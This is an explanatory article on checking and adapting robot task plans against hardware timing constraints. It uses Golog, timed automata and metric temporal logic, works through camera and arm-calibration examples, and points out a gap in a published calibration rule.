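# Checking and adapting robot plans against the timing of real hardware

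## Why can a correct plan fail on a real robot?

Task planning means working out which actions a robot should take, and in what order, to reach a goal. A planner uses a simplified description of the world, in which "pick up the cup" is a single step with a fixed condition for its use and a fixed result. It produces an abstract plan, which is a sequence of these steps that ignores how a particular robot carries them out. The robot's platform (its hardware and low-level software) adds its own conditions. For example, a camera needs time to start, and an arm may need calibrating before it can grip anything.

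Since the mid-2000s, researchers, many of them at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, have developed methods that account for these conditions without rewriting the planner's description. They describe the platform with timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks, and write the requirements in a logic for order and elapsed time, usually metric temporal logic (MTL). An algorithm then works out which extra steps the robot needs and when, or shows that no extra steps would be enough.

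### A robot that fetches an object

Hofmann and Lakemeyer (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Golog Programs over Finite Domains with Metric Temporal Constraints*, describe a carrier robot at a place m1 that has to fetch an object o1 from a second place, m2. The abstract plan is to drive to m2 and pick up o1. This is correct by the planner's description, because the robot is free to drive, will be beside the object when it picks, and will hold the object afterwards. On the real robot, however, the arm may still need calibrating. During calibration the arm moves to determine the positions of its joints, so it needs free space, which only m1 has. If the robot leaves m1 with an uncalibrated arm, it gets stuck at m2, where it can neither pick up the object nor calibrate.

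*Transforming Robotic Plans with Timed Automata to Solve Temporal Platform Constraints* (Viehmann, Hofmann and Lakemeyer, 2021) describes a similar robot with a camera that must be on while the robot picks something up. The camera needs a few seconds to warm up first, and it should be off while the robot drives, to save computing power. A robot with both this camera and an arm that needs calibrating could therefore calibrate the arm at m1, drive, switch the camera on shortly before arriving, and pick up the object.

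Robot control software usually handles such details in three layers, according to Hofmann (2023) in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*. The bottom layer runs the motors and sensors directly. The middle layer combines these basic operations into simple tasks, such as driving to a place or grasping an object. The top layer decides which tasks to carry out; it sends a command such as "pick" to the layer below and receives a report of success or failure. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) similarly separates planning from execution, pairing a high-level plan with a timed automaton for the platform.

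This arrangement works well as long as everything a task needs can happen inside the task. Suppose the "pick" routine switches on the camera. The robot arrives, receives the command, and stands still while the camera boots. The camera in Hofmann's thesis takes four to six seconds, so twenty picks add 80 to 120 seconds of waiting. Keeping the camera on all the time removes the wait, but uses power and computation on images the robot does not use. On the logistics robot Hofmann describes, a running camera may also interfere with the light barrier of the machine the robot serves.

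No setting inside the routine can solve this, because the right moment to switch on depends on when the next pick comes, and whether to switch off afterwards depends on whether another pick follows soon. Only the top layer has that information. Calibration is harder because waiting does not help. By the time the middle layer receives "pick", the robot has left the one place where its arm could move freely.

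The opposite approach is to let the planner choose every action, including those of the camera and arm. Hofmann and Viehmann and colleagues argue against this mainly because it requires more computation. Each component multiplies the number of states a search may have to distinguish. For example, a camera with three states and an arm with seven can multiply it by up to 21. Viehmann and colleagues compared the two approaches on a household task and found that planning without the platform and adding its steps afterwards was much faster on the complex instances.

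Putting hardware details in a planning domain also has a practical drawback, because the domain would then fit only one type of robot. Hofmann describes two robots that a planner would treat as the same, since both can move around and pick up and put down objects. One has a long arm but conventional wheels, and must align itself carefully before it grasps. The other can move sideways but has to drive right up to a machine before it can hand over or collect a workpiece.

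Hiding the details in the lower layers also rules out proofs about them. Nobody can verify that a robot never lifts a heavy object for more than ten seconds if the model contains no arm and no seconds. Hence the third option, which is to model the platform explicitly but separately and to combine it with the plan only afterwards. (A correct plan can of course fail for other reasons, such as a gripper that drops the object. Hofmann treats noisy sensors and unreliable actions with separate, probabilistic methods.)

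### Golog: actions and programs

An algorithm that inserts steps into a plan needs an exact account of what each action requires and changes, so that the new steps don't break the plan. Hofmann and Lakemeyer use a variant of the situation calculus, a logical language for action and change that McCarthy introduced in 1963 and Reiter later refined. A situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. A fluent is a statement whose truth can change between situations, such as Holding(o), which means "the robot holds object o".

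The description of a domain, known as a basic action theory, contains the facts that are true at the start and a precondition for every action. It also contains one rule for every fluent, the successor state axiom, which fixes the fluent's truth after any action whatever. In Hofmann's thesis the rule for Holding amounts to this:

Holding(o) is true after action a if and only if a = pick(o), or Holding(o) was true before and a ≠ put(o).

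When a robot drives to the kitchen, the hallway light and nearly everything else stay as they were. Listing these non-effects for every action would be impractical. With one rule per fluent, the modeler does not need to list them, because the rule for the hallway light does not mention driving.

Golog, a programming language that Levesque and colleagues presented in 1997, builds programs out of such actions. Hofmann and Lakemeyer use the following constructs, where δ stands for any program:

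- an action, which can happen only if its precondition holds;
- a test, φ?, which lets the program go on only if φ is true at that moment;
- a sequence, δ₁; δ₂;
- a choice between two programs, δ₁ | δ₂, or a choice of an object, πx. δ(x), which runs δ with some object in place of x;
- an iteration, δ*, which repeats δ any number of times, including none;
- concurrency, δ₁ ∥ δ₂, which interleaves the steps of two programs one at a time. This construct comes from ConGolog, an extension published in 2000.

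Conditionals and loops can be built from these. "If φ then δ₁ else δ₂" is the choice [φ?; δ₁] | [¬φ?; δ₂], in which the tests block the wrong branch, and "while φ do δ" is [φ?; δ]*; ¬φ?. When a program leaves choices open, the Golog interpreter searches for a way to complete it. In the original language, this search finishes before the robot makes its first move. The programmer decides how much to leave open. A program with no open choices runs like any other program. At the other extreme, a program can keep picking arbitrary actions until a goal holds, which makes it a planning problem.

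Driving and picking take time, but actions in the situation calculus are instantaneous. Hofmann and Lakemeyer therefore split each lasting action into a start and an end, as Pinto proposed in 1994, and use a fluent Perf that is true in between. Other actions can then happen during that interval, so a camera can boot while the robot drives. The split also lets them specify that the robot controls only the start of an action, such as when it sets off but not when it arrives.

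With the prefixes s_ for start and e_ for end, their program for fetching an object has this form:

```
π from. RAt(from)?;  π o. π to. At(o, to)?;
s_goto(from, to);  e_goto(from, to);  s_pick(o);  e_pick(o)
```

RAt(l) means that the robot is at l, and At(o, l) means that object o is at l. The first line chooses a place and tests that the robot is there, then chooses an object and the place where it lies. If the robot is at m1 and o1 is at m2, only one set of choices passes the tests, so the program has exactly one sequence of actions: s_goto(m1, m2), e_goto(m1, m2), s_pick(o1), e_pick(o1).

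Every precondition holds along the way. The robot may start an action if it is not performing another one, and a pick also requires the robot and object to be in the same place. Holding(o1) is true at the end, so the program is correct according to its own action theory. However, the program leaves the timing open. Hofmann and Lakemeyer note that the time stamps of a run can be changed freely, as long as time does not go backwards, and the result is still a run of the program. This leaves room for platform steps.

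RAt(m1) becomes false at s_goto, when the drive starts, and RAt(m2) becomes true only at e_goto, when it ends. In the theory, the robot is therefore at no location during the drive. A rule that allows calibration only at a spacious place thus forbids calibrating the arm on the way, so calibration has to finish before the drive begins.

### Timed automata: what the hardware can do

The fetch program doesn't represent the camera or how long anything takes. Timed automata, which Alur and Dill described in 1994, can represent both. A timed automaton has a finite set of states, usually called locations, with labeled transitions between them, and a finite set of clocks. All clocks start at zero and advance at the same rate. A transition can have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the transition happens, and it can reset some clocks to zero. A location can have an invariant,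 a condition that must hold as long as the automaton stays there. Each guard or invariant is a comparison between a clock and a fixed number, such as x ≥ 30, or several such comparisons joined by "and".

A requirement that Hofmann mentions makes a convenient example. A robot should carry a heavy object for at most two minutes, to protect its arm from overheating, and should then rest the arm for thirty seconds. Two locations and one clock x suffice for this:

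```
resting  --- lift  (guard x ≥ 30, reset x) --->  carrying
carrying --- put   (no guard, reset x)     --->  resting
invariant of carrying:  x ≤ 120
```

The automaton begins in *resting* with x = 0. The guard holds from second 30 onwards, so a lift can happen then, but it doesn't have to because *resting* has no invariant. If the lift happens at second 35, it resets x to zero. The automaton can then stay in *carrying* only while x is at most 120, so a put must happen by second 155. If the put happens at second 100, it resets x and starts the rest period, so the next lift can happen at second 130 at the earliest.

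The record of such a run is a timed word, a sequence of events with their times. If a run has to end in the location *resting*, the automaton accepts the word (lift, 35) (put, 100) (lift, 130) (put, 250), whose second carry lasts exactly 120 seconds. It rejects (lift, 35) (put, 160), because the invariant fails after 155 seconds. It also rejects any word that begins with (lift, 10), because the clock starts at zero, as if the robot had just put something down. A modeler who does not want this has to add a separate starting location.

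Guards and invariants are easy to confuse, but only an invariant can force the automaton to leave a state by a deadline, because a guard merely permits a transition. If we replaced the invariant with a guard x ≤ 120 on the put transition, the automaton could stay in *carrying* past the deadline, and the object would then stay in the gripper forever.

Hofmann chose this formalism partly for practical reasons. A state machine can directly represent the natural states of components such as cameras, and the clocks add the timing. More expressive models exist, notably hybrid automata, whose variables can follow differential equations, but basic questions about these models are often undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case.

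### Metric temporal logic: what the plan needs

An automaton for the camera describes how the camera can behave, but not how that behavior must relate to the plan. For example, it does not require the camera to be on when the robot grasps something. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Koymans introduced in 1990, can express such requirements. An MTL formula is true or false of a timed word, a sequence in which each entry gives a time and the set of statements true at that time.

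The central operator is "until" with an interval. The formula φ U_I ψ holds at an entry if ψ is true at some later entry, the time between the two entries lies in the interval I, and φ is true at every entry strictly between them. "Eventually", F_I φ, means φ is true at some later entry within I, and is short for "true U_I φ". "Always", G_I φ, means φ is true at every later entry within I, and is short for ¬F_I ¬φ. Without an interval, the operators range over all later entries.

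Hofmann gives the example cam_on U_[1,2] grasping: the robot must grasp the object between one and two time units from now, and until then the camera must be on. Take the word

({cam_on}, 0)  ({cam_on}, 0.8)  ({cam_on, grasping}, 1.5)

and evaluate the formula at the first entry. *Grasping* is true at the third entry, which comes 1.5 units later and so within the interval. The only entry in between, at 0.8, contains *cam_on*. The formula is true. So are F_[1,2] grasping and G cam_on, while F_[0,1] grasping is false, because the grasp comes too late for it. If the camera were off at 0.8, or the grasp came at 2.3, the "until" formula would be false as well.

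Under this definition, the formula can be true even if the camera is never on, which the English paraphrase does not show. In the word ({}, 0) ({grasping}, 1.5), for example, *cam_on* never holds, but the formula is true because "until" requires *cam_on* only at entries strictly between the first and the last, and there are none. A stricter version, cam_on ∧ (cam_on U_[1,2] (cam_on ∧ grasping)), also requires the camera to be on at both ends, so it is correctly false for this word.

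The loophole exists because, under the point-based reading of MTL, a formula refers only to the moments recorded in the word, not to the time between them. Hofmann adopts this reading because observations in the situation calculus also occur only when an action does. This is harmless if every change in the camera's state produces its own entry, but whoever writes the requirement has to state explicitly what must be true at the grasp.

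### From interval relations to clock times

The first attempts to attach requirements of this kind to Golog programs used relations between time intervals. Allen showed in 1983 that two intervals can be related in thirteen ways, including *before*, *during* and *meets*, where one interval ends exactly as the other begins. *Representing Flexible Temporal Behaviors in the Situation Calculus* (Finzi and Pirri, 2005) added these relations to the situation calculus.

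Finzi and Pirri give every component of a robot its own timeline. In their example, one timeline records where a mobile robot is and another records what its engine is doing. The robot can be at a place only during a period when the engine is stopped, and a drive to a place must end exactly when the robot's stay there begins. They translate such rules into a network of constraints on start and end times, which a solver can check for consistency. They also adapt the Golog interpreter to plans that leave these times open within limits, so that the robot can choose them during execution.

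*Self-Maintenance for Autonomous Robots controlled by READYLOG* (Schiffer, Wortmann and Lakemeyer, 2010) applies Allen's relations to the robot's own maintenance. A typical constraint is "calibrate arm BEFORE manipulate". Just before the robot performs a task action, an interpreter looks up the constraints on that action, solves a small ordering problem and inserts any missing maintenance actions. Maintenance has its own action theory, and constraints may only lead from the task to maintenance, so that maintenance cannot invalidate the task.

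Schiffer and colleagues deliberately used relations without numbers because they are easier to write and spare the robot from computing explicit times. These relations are too coarse for a camera, because one that started an hour ago satisfies BEFORE just as well as one that started five seconds ago. If the robot looks up constraints one action at a time, a calibration tied to the pick would come up only at m2, where there is no room for it. The designer would have to tie it to the drive instead, as Schiffer and colleagues do with a laser range finder in their worked example.

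*Constraint-Based Online Transformation of Abstract Plans into Executable Robot Actions* (Hofmann, Mataré and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a platform expert model each component and its constraints, including timing, while an agent programmer writes the high-level behavior without having to consider them. The robot combines the two during execution. In the paper's example, the camera must have been running for at least one second before it detects anything, and it may run only if the robot will use it within the next two seconds. The arm takes four to five seconds to calibrate, so calibration must start at least five seconds before the arm is due to move.

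The paper was a proposal with no implementation or experiments. Hofmann and colleagues expected that the robot would sometimes have to change the plan itself, for instance by going to look for landmarks before a delicate manipulation, so they wanted to put the transformation inside the Golog interpreter.

The algorithm that Viehmann and colleagues published three years later is more conservative. It adds platform actions to the plan but never removes or reorders existing actions, which limits what it can repair. If the fetch robot starts in a cramped corner with an uncalibrated arm, and its plan leads straight to m2, no added platform action will help, because the plan never takes the robot to a place with enough room to calibrate.

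## How are hardware and its timing requirements described?

Before an algorithm can add platform actions to a plan, engineers must write a timed automaton for each component and a set of platform constraints, which are MTL formulas that link the plan's actions to component states. Every later proof depends on these descriptions, so later steps will not correct errors in them. Some errors are hard to see: one published rule is meant to stop a robot from picking with an uncalibrated arm, but it allows this after a ten-second wait.

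### The camera

Viehmann and colleagues model a camera with three states and two clocks. Clock w measures the time since the camera started warming up, and clock r measures the time since it started running.

```
off      --- boot      (no guard, reset w)           --->  warm-up
warm-up  --- no-op     (guard w > 2, reset r)        --->  running
running  --- shut-off  (guard r < 30, reset r and w) --->  off
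running  --- no-op     (guard r = 30, reset r and w) --->  off
invariant of warm-up:  w < 4
invariant of running:  r ≤ 30
```

The state *off* has no invariant, so the camera can stay off indefinitely. Once the robot boots the camera, the guard w > 2 prevents it from being ready within two seconds, and the invariant w < 4 forces it to be ready before four seconds. The label "no-op" marks a change that happens without a command. If the robot boots the camera at second 10, the camera will start running between seconds 12 and 14. If it starts at second 13, the robot can shut it off at any time before second 43, when the camera switches itself off.

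Because the camera switches off automatically, a pick that needs it running throughout can last at most 30 seconds, no matter when the robot boots the camera. A 20-second pick is possible, but the robot must not boot the camera too early. If the camera is ready at second 13, the pick has to start by second 23.

The automaton allows any warm-up time between two and four seconds without specifying what determines it. In Viehmann and colleagues' method, the algorithm chooses the time, so an adapted plan may work only if the camera warms up quickly. For a plan to work with every possible warm-up time, the model must separate controllable actions from environment actions. The numbers have to come from measurements of the real camera.

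### The arm

Hofmann and Lakemeyer model a robot arm as going from uncalibrated to calibrating to calibrated. The robot chooses when to start calibration, but when it ends depends on the environment. Each transition specifies an action and the statements that are true afterward, such as *Calibrating* or *Calibrated*, so a constraint can refer to the arm's state in the same way as it refers to the program's fluents.

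This is enough for an arm that needs calibrating once, but the gripper on the logistics robots in Viehmann's 2019 master's thesis loses precision with use and needs recalibrating after two grasping tasks. The thesis, from which the 2021 method developed, models this with six states: *precise*, *usage1*, *semi-precise*, *usage2*, *uncalibrated* and *calibrate*. The *calibrate* state takes 20 seconds and leads back to *precise*.

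Timed automata have no counters, which is why each use needs a state of its own. A gripper that tolerates ten uses would need about twenty states, and a count without an upper limit would not fit at all. (Some other methods use richer platform models with unbounded variables.)

Nothing forces the gripper automaton to leave the state *precise*, so a plan could contain fifty picks while the model of the gripper never changes state. Hofmann, who uses a similar model, therefore adds a constraint that the gripper must be in one of its usage states during every manipulation. More generally, Viehmann notes that a designer has to rule out unwanted behavior of the model as well as describe the intended behavior, because a search for a fast plan does not penalize pointless platform actions that take no time.

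### Several components at once

The method combines the automata of several components into a product to treat them as one platform. Each state of the product contains one state from each component, for example (*warm-up*, *calibrating*). The product keeps all the clocks. When two components change state together, both guards must hold and both sets of clock resets apply.

In Hofmann and Lakemeyer's definition, every step of the product consists of one transition from each automaton. They give the automata self-loops, which are transitions from a state back to itself, so that one part can change state while the other does not. Without self-loops, a camera could not boot unless the arm also changed state.

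The number of states multiplies because every state of one component can occur with every state of the others. A camera with three states and an arm with three states have nine combinations. A larger example in Viehmann's thesis has a perception unit with seven states, the gripper with six states, and up to four communication units, which each have three states and send instructions to one machine. The middle column of the table gives the product of these numbers. The right-hand column gives the average sizes that Viehmann measured after combining the components with random plans of 50 actions and their constraints.

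| Components | Combinations of states | States with a 50-action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Perception unit | 7 | 660 |
| Gripper | 6 | 284 |
| Perception unit and gripper | 42 | 2,915 |
| with 1 communication unit | 126 | 3,471 |
| with 2 communication units | 378 | 4,952 |
| with 3 communication units | 1,134 | 6,673 |
| with 4 communication units | 3,402 | 11,806 |

The encoding needs roughly one copy of the platform for each action in the plan. For the full set of components, that would be about 170,000 states, but the measured number is less than a tenth of this because the constraints rule out most combinations at most points in the plan. For example, a communication unit must be idle unless a workpiece is waiting in its machine. Constraints can also add states. The perception unit alone needs 660 states, not the 357 that 51 copies of seven states would give, because some constraints require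 several copies of the same part of the plan.

The product treats components as independent, so Viehmann combines dependent components into a single automaton. For example, the perception unit contains a depth camera and an infrared sensor that detects whether the gripper holds something. The camera interferes with the sensor both while it is on and for a short time after it turns off, so a guard in the automaton allows the sensor check only once the camera has been off for two seconds.

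### Keeping the plan and the platform apart

The plan and the platform share no symbols. Platform actions, such as booting the camera, are not actions of the plan, and platform states are not fluents of the planner's domain. The methods also assume that neither side changes the other's state, so driving the robot does not calibrate its arm, for example. Only constraints connect the two sides, and a constraint may refer to both, such as the rule that the robot must be in a spacious place while it calibrates.

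This assumption makes the adaptation much simpler. The algorithm of Viehmann and colleagues uses no information about what the plan's actions require or change, so it works with any planner that produces a sequence of actions. For Golog programs, Hofmann and Lakemeyer prove that if we delete the platform actions from any run of the controlled robot, we get a run of the original program, with the same fluents true at every point. This holds because no platform action appears in the rules that determine the program's fluents, so none can change them.

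Real hardware does not always behave this way. Viehmann gives the example of a robot that has to recharge. Its plan is to drive from the start to a table and from there to a door:

goto(START, TABLE), goto(TABLE, DOOR)

If the platform model inserts a trip to the charging station after the first drive, the robot is no longer at the table when the second drive begins, so the second drive's precondition fails. The designer could include the return trip in the inserted action, but the algorithm does not check for this.

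Calibration can break the assumption too. The planner's fluent *Holding* should change only when the robot picks something up or puts it down, but according to Hofmann, recalibrating the gripper would make the robot drop the object it holds. The theorem would still be true, because it is about the fluent in the model, which stays true even after the robot drops the real object.

A constraint can prevent this accident. Hofmann forbids calibration from the end of any grasp to the start of the next release. Viehmann's thesis, which describes the drop as a small risk rather than a certainty, forbids calibration only while the robot holds a workpiece that it will put on a machine's conveyor belt. Some workpieces instead go into a narrow slide as payment for material. This placement needs high precision, so the thesis requires a fresh calibration after the grasp, with the workpiece still in the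 gripper, despite a risk of dropping it that the robot's model does not include.

The recharging robot's plan is harder to repair because the robot cannot avoid charging. If a platform action unavoidably affects the world the planner models, it belongs in the planning domain.

### Absolute times, relative times and until-chains

Viehmann and colleagues use three types of constraint, two of which concern only the timing of the plan. The formulas refer to the plan's actions by number using the statement PlanOrder(i), which is true exactly when the plan's i-th action happens. This statement is necessary because added platform actions shift the positions of the plan's actions in the sequence.

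- An absolute time, abs(i, I), requires the i-th action to happen within the interval I after the beginning. As a formula it is F_I PlanOrder(i).
- A relative time, rel(i, j, I), requires action j to follow action i after a time in I. As a formula it is F[PlanOrder(i) ∧ F_I PlanOrder(j)].
- An until-chain links a stretch of the plan to the platform. It names a start action, an end action, and a list of platform conditions with intervals. Whenever the start action is followed by the end action, the platform has to meet the conditions one after another in between, each for a time in its interval.

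For the fetch plan s_goto, e_goto, s_pick, e_pick, the constraint rel(1, 2, [30, 45)) means the drive takes at least 30 and less than 45 seconds. With rel(2, 3, [0, 0]), the robot has to start the pick as soon as it arrives, and with rel(3, 4, [15, 20]), the pick takes 15 to 20 seconds. An until-chain for the drive has two successive conditions. The camera is first off for any length of time, and then it may be in any state for at most four seconds, so the robot can boot it only near the end of the drive. Another chain has one condition, that the camera runs throughout the pick.

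The timing constraints are easy to forget because the duration of an action seems obvious. Viehmann and colleagues give an example without them, in which the robot boots the camera at second 0, the camera is running by second 3, and the pick starts and ends at second 3. This run satisfies the chain for the pick, although the pick takes no time. Requiring 15 to 20 seconds between the start and end of the pick rules the run out, and moving the end to second 18 repairs it.

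Until-chains can also constrain a task's duration indirectly. In Viehmann's thesis, the robot must match camera images to a stored shape at the start of every grasping task. The matching takes 5 to 10 seconds, and the chain then requires exactly 10 seconds without further matching before the task ends. The task therefore lasts 15 to 20 seconds, although the chain seems to constrain only the camera. Viehmann warns designers about this effect because a chain could also contradict the durations the planner expects.

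Written out in MTL, in the version from Hofmann's thesis, the chain for the pick amounts to:

G[ (s_pick ∧ (¬s_pick U e_pick)) ⊃ (running ∧ ((running ∧ ¬e_pick) U e_pick)) ]

Here ⊃ means "implies". The part before it finds each start of a pick with its matching end, and the part after it is the requirement. The first "running" in the requirement is needed because "until" ignores the entry at which it is evaluated. Without it, a pick with the camera off could satisfy the formula. Viehmann's thesis points this out and uses a modified "until" to avoid the problem. The 2021 paper uses the ordinary "until", so its formula, read literally, allows such a pick. The paper's algorithm still rules it out by deleting every state between the pick's start and end where the camera is not running.

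### What the restricted language leaves out

Full MTL allows any nesting of its operators and lets any statement trigger a requirement. In the restricted language, only the plan's actions can be triggers, and every requirement has one of the three forms. The algorithm can therefore determine where in the plan each constraint applies before it assigns any times.

Viehmann's thesis explains why triggers that depend on fluents would spoil this. Suppose a gripper has to move to a parking position whenever *Holding* is true, and picking from a conveyor belt succeeds only during every other ten-second period. Whether the robot holds anything then depends on when it picks. The algorithm is still computing that time, so it cannot determine whether the constraint applies. If the trigger is the pick action, the constraint applies whether or not the pick succeeds.

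The thesis also had rules about the time around a single action, for example that the camera must have been warming up or running for two seconds before every pick. These rules used operators that refer to the past. Combined with until-chains, the rules could express versions of Allen's interval relations with added durations. The 2021 paper does not use these rules.

Some requirements need rewording to fit the restricted language. Hofmann and Lakemeyer's rule about spacious places is triggered by a state of the arm and constrains the robot's location, and the language allows neither. For the fetch plan, an until-chain that forbids calibration from the start of the drive to the end of the plan has the same effect. But the chain needs an action to mark its end, and the plan has no later drive that could serve as one. Viehmann's thesis solves this kind of problem by adding artificial actions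 that mark the start and end of every plan.

The restriction makes the search much easier, but someone has to translate each rule this way. Full MTL lets an engineer write the rule about spacious places directly, though it also creates more opportunities for mistakes.

### A calibration rule with a gap

Hofmann and Lakemeyer's other rule for the arm is:

G(¬Calibrated ⊃ ¬F_<10 ∃p. Perf(pick(p)))

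In words, whenever the arm is uncalibrated, the robot must not be picking within the next 10 seconds. They conclude that the robot has to calibrate before it picks, but this does not follow under their pointwise semantics, which evaluates a formula only at the entries of a timed word. The counterexample below is not in their paper, but it uses only their definitions.

For example, a robot whose arm is never calibrated sets off at second 0, arrives at second 20, starts the pick at second 30 and finishes at second 35. Because the arm is uncalibrated at every entry, the rule requires that no pick be in progress at any entry less than 10 seconds after an earlier one.

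| Time | Event | Later entries less than 10 seconds away | Pick in progress there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive starts | none | – |
| 20 | Drive ends | none, since the pick starts exactly 10 seconds later | – |
| 30 | Pick starts | end of the pick, at 35 | no, it has just ended |
| 35 | Pick ends | none | – |

The rule holds at every entry, although the robot picks with an uncalibrated arm. It holds even at second 30, when a pick is in progress, because F covers only strictly later entries and the pick is over by the next one. The rule about spacious places also holds, because the robot never calibrates. The robot that should have been stuck at m2 can therefore satisfy both rules by waiting there for ten seconds. Replacing "less than 10" with "at most 10" would not help, since the robot could wait for eleven.

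A continuous-time semantics would forbid this behavior, because it evaluates the formula at every instant. At second 25, for example, the arm is uncalibrated and a pick will be in progress five seconds later, which violates the rule. The pointwise semantics allows the behavior only because the word has no entry at second 25. If an unrelated component such as the camera booted at that moment, the word would have an entry there and the rule would be false, even though the arm moved in the same way.

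The pointwise semantics can also be too strict. Viehmann's thesis considers a rule that a component must be in a certain state at some time between five and seven seconds after an action. If the component has been in that state all along, the rule should be true, but under the pointwise semantics it is false unless something happens within those two seconds. The thesis therefore adds dummy "observe" actions, which create an entry without changing anything. With an observe action at every small time step, the pointwise semantics comes close to continuous monitoring.

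These complications are worth accepting because, as Hofmann explains, an algorithm can decide whether an MTL formula is satisfiable under the pointwise semantics on finite words, while no algorithm can do so in general under the continuous semantics.

The gap in the calibration rule is easy to close without changing the semantics:

G((∃p. Perf(pick(p))) ⊃ Calibrated)

This formula requires the arm to be calibrated at every entry where a pick is in progress. The start of a pick always creates such an entry, so the word above violates the formula at second 30. Losing calibration during a pick would also create an entry. In the restricted language, an until-chain with the condition *calibrated* from s_pick to e_pick expresses the same requirement.

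The new formula drops the ten seconds, which may or may not matter. In continuous time, the original rule also means that the robot has to wait ten seconds after calibrating before it picks. If the arm really needs this time to settle, a second formula can demand it:

G(e_calibrate ⊃ ¬F_<10 ∃p. Perf(pick(p)))

Here e_calibrate stands for the end of the calibration. Since this event and the start of the pick both create entries, the formula detects every pick that starts too soon.

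## How is a fixed plan adapted to the hardware?

The method that Viehmann and colleagues published in 2021 takes a finished plan, a platform automaton and constraints in the restricted language. It either returns the same plan with platform actions added and a time for every action, or reports that no such version exists. Their program, taptenc, is freely available.

The method builds one large timed automaton that represents both the plan and the platform and has a final state called *fin*. A run can reach *fin* only if it carries out the whole plan and meets every constraint. A model checker, a program that searches an automaton's possible runs, then looks for one that reaches *fin*. This search is standard, so most of the method consists of building the automaton.

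Hofmann names two simplifications that make this possible. The input is a single sequence of actions rather than a program with tests and choices. The algorithm may also choose the time of every event, including the end of a drive, although in reality that time often depends on the world (see the next section).

### The plan as a line of states

The example in the 2021 paper is the fetch plan s_goto, e_goto, s_pick, e_pick, with the constraints from the previous section:

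- The drive takes at least 30 and less than 45 seconds.
- The pick starts as soon as the robot arrives, and takes 15 to 20 seconds.
- The camera is off during the drive, but may be in any state for the last four seconds.
- The camera runs throughout the pick.

The camera is the one described earlier, which warms up in two to four seconds and switches itself off after running for 30.

At first the algorithm ignores the camera. It creates one state for each action of the plan, adds *start* and *fin*, and connects them in a line. A clock x measures the time since the last action.

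```
start    --- s_goto  (no guard, reset x)      --->  driving
driving  --- e_goto  (guard x ≥ 30, reset x)  --->  arrived
arrived  --- s_pick  (no guard, reset x)      --->  picking
picking  --- e_pick  (guard x ≥ 15, reset x)  --->  done
done     --- no action, no guard              --->  fin
invariant of driving:  x < 45
invariant of arrived:  x ≤ 0
invariant of picking:  x ≤ 20
```

(Viehmann and colleagues name each state after the action that leads to it. The names here are easier to read.)

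Each relative time adds a reset, a guard and an invariant. For the drive, s_goto resets the clock, the guard x ≥ 30 prevents an early arrival, and the invariant x < 45 prevents a late one. The invariant x ≤ 0 of *arrived* lets no time pass there, so the pick must start at the moment of arrival.

One clock is enough here because every constraint links two neighboring actions. A constraint between actions that are further apart needs its own clock. For example, to require the whole job to finish within 60 seconds, the algorithm would reset a second clock at s_goto and add the bound of 60 to the invariants of *driving*, *arrived* and *picking*. For constraints on absolute times, it uses a clock that never resets.

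The upper bounds could also be guards on the later transitions, since every run has to take them to reach *fin*. Viehmann's thesis uses invariants instead because the model checker can then abandon a run as soon as it is too late, without first following it to the guarded transition.

The paper's first theorem is that this line has a run to *fin* with a given set of action times if and only if those times satisfy all the plan's absolute and relative constraints. For example, the robot can set off at second 0, arrive at second 38 and finish the pick at second 55, but it cannot arrive at second 50.

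### A copy of the camera in every state

The algorithm next replaces every state of the line except *fin* with a complete copy of the camera automaton. The line has five such states and the camera has three, so the result has 15 states plus *fin*. Each of the 15 combines a plan state with a camera state, for example (*driving*, *warm-up*), and has the invariants of both.

The transitions within a copy are the camera's, so the camera can boot, become ready and shut off while the robot drives. The plan's actions lead from one copy to the next and never change the camera's state. For example, e_goto leads from (*driving*, *off*) to (*arrived*, *off*), from (*driving*, *warm-up*) to (*arrived*, *warm-up*), and so on.

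By the second theorem, every run of this automaton to *fin* still satisfies the absolute and relative constraints, and the platform actions in it form a valid run of the camera. For instance, the camera never boots in one second. But nothing links the camera to the plan yet, so a run can reach *fin* with the camera off the whole time.

### Deleting what the until-chains forbid

For each until-chain, the algorithm finds every place in the plan where the chain applies and rebuilds that part of the automaton. In the example, the simpler of the two chains is the one for the pick, which requires only that the camera runs. The algorithm deletes *off* and *warm-up* from the *picking* copy, along with all transitions to them, so the action s_pick can happen only if the camera is already running.

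The chain for the drive has two conditions, so the algorithm makes a copy of the *driving* part for each. The copy for the early drive keeps only the camera state *off*. The copy for the late drive keeps all three camera states, and a new clock c limits the stay there to four seconds.

```
driving, early:  off
driving, late:   off, warm-up, running     (invariant c ≤ 4)
```

The action s_goto leads only into the early part, and e_goto leads only out of the late part, so every run has to pass through the early part and then the late part. A run can change from early to late either while the camera stays off or at the moment it boots, so the camera cannot boot before the change. Both ways reset c, so the robot has to arrive within four seconds of the change.

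If a condition also has a minimum duration, the algorithm adds a guard to the transitions that leave its copy. (The formula in the 2021 paper takes this minimum from the next condition instead, which appears to be a slip. Hofmann's version and Viehmann's thesis use the condition that the run is leaving. In the example it makes no difference, because both minimums are zero.)

The finished automaton has 15 states: three before the drive, four during it, three on arrival, one during the pick, three afterward, and *fin*. The third theorem states that the complete automaton has a run to *fin* if and only if some choice of times and added platform actions lets the plan satisfy all the constraints. So any schedule the method returns satisfies the model's constraints, and the method finds a solution if one exists.

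### A schedule for the example

The example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the robot sets off at second 0, boots the camera at second b, and arrives at second a. The camera takes w seconds to warm up.

- The duration of the drive requires 30 ≤ a < 45.
- The chain for the drive allows a boot only in the last four seconds, so a − b ≤ 4.
- The pick starts on arrival and needs a running camera, so b + w ≤ a. Since w is more than 2, this means a − b > 2.

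The boot therefore has to come more than two and at most four seconds before the arrival. If the robot arrives as early as possible, at second 30, the boot can come at any time from second 26 until just before second 28. A boot at second 27 with a warm-up of three seconds gives this schedule:

| Second | Event | State of the plan | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s_goto: drive starts | driving, early | off |
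| 27 | boot | driving, late | warm-up |
| 30 | camera is ready | driving, late | running |
| 30 | e_goto: robot arrives | arrived | running |
| 30 | s_pick: pick starts | picking | running |
| 45 | e_pick: pick ends | done | running |

No schedule can be shorter than 45 seconds, because the drive takes at least 30 and the pick at least 15. The camera therefore adds no time.

None of the constraints applies after the pick, so the schedule leaves the camera on until it switches itself off at second 60. To turn it off sooner, a designer has to add another constraint.

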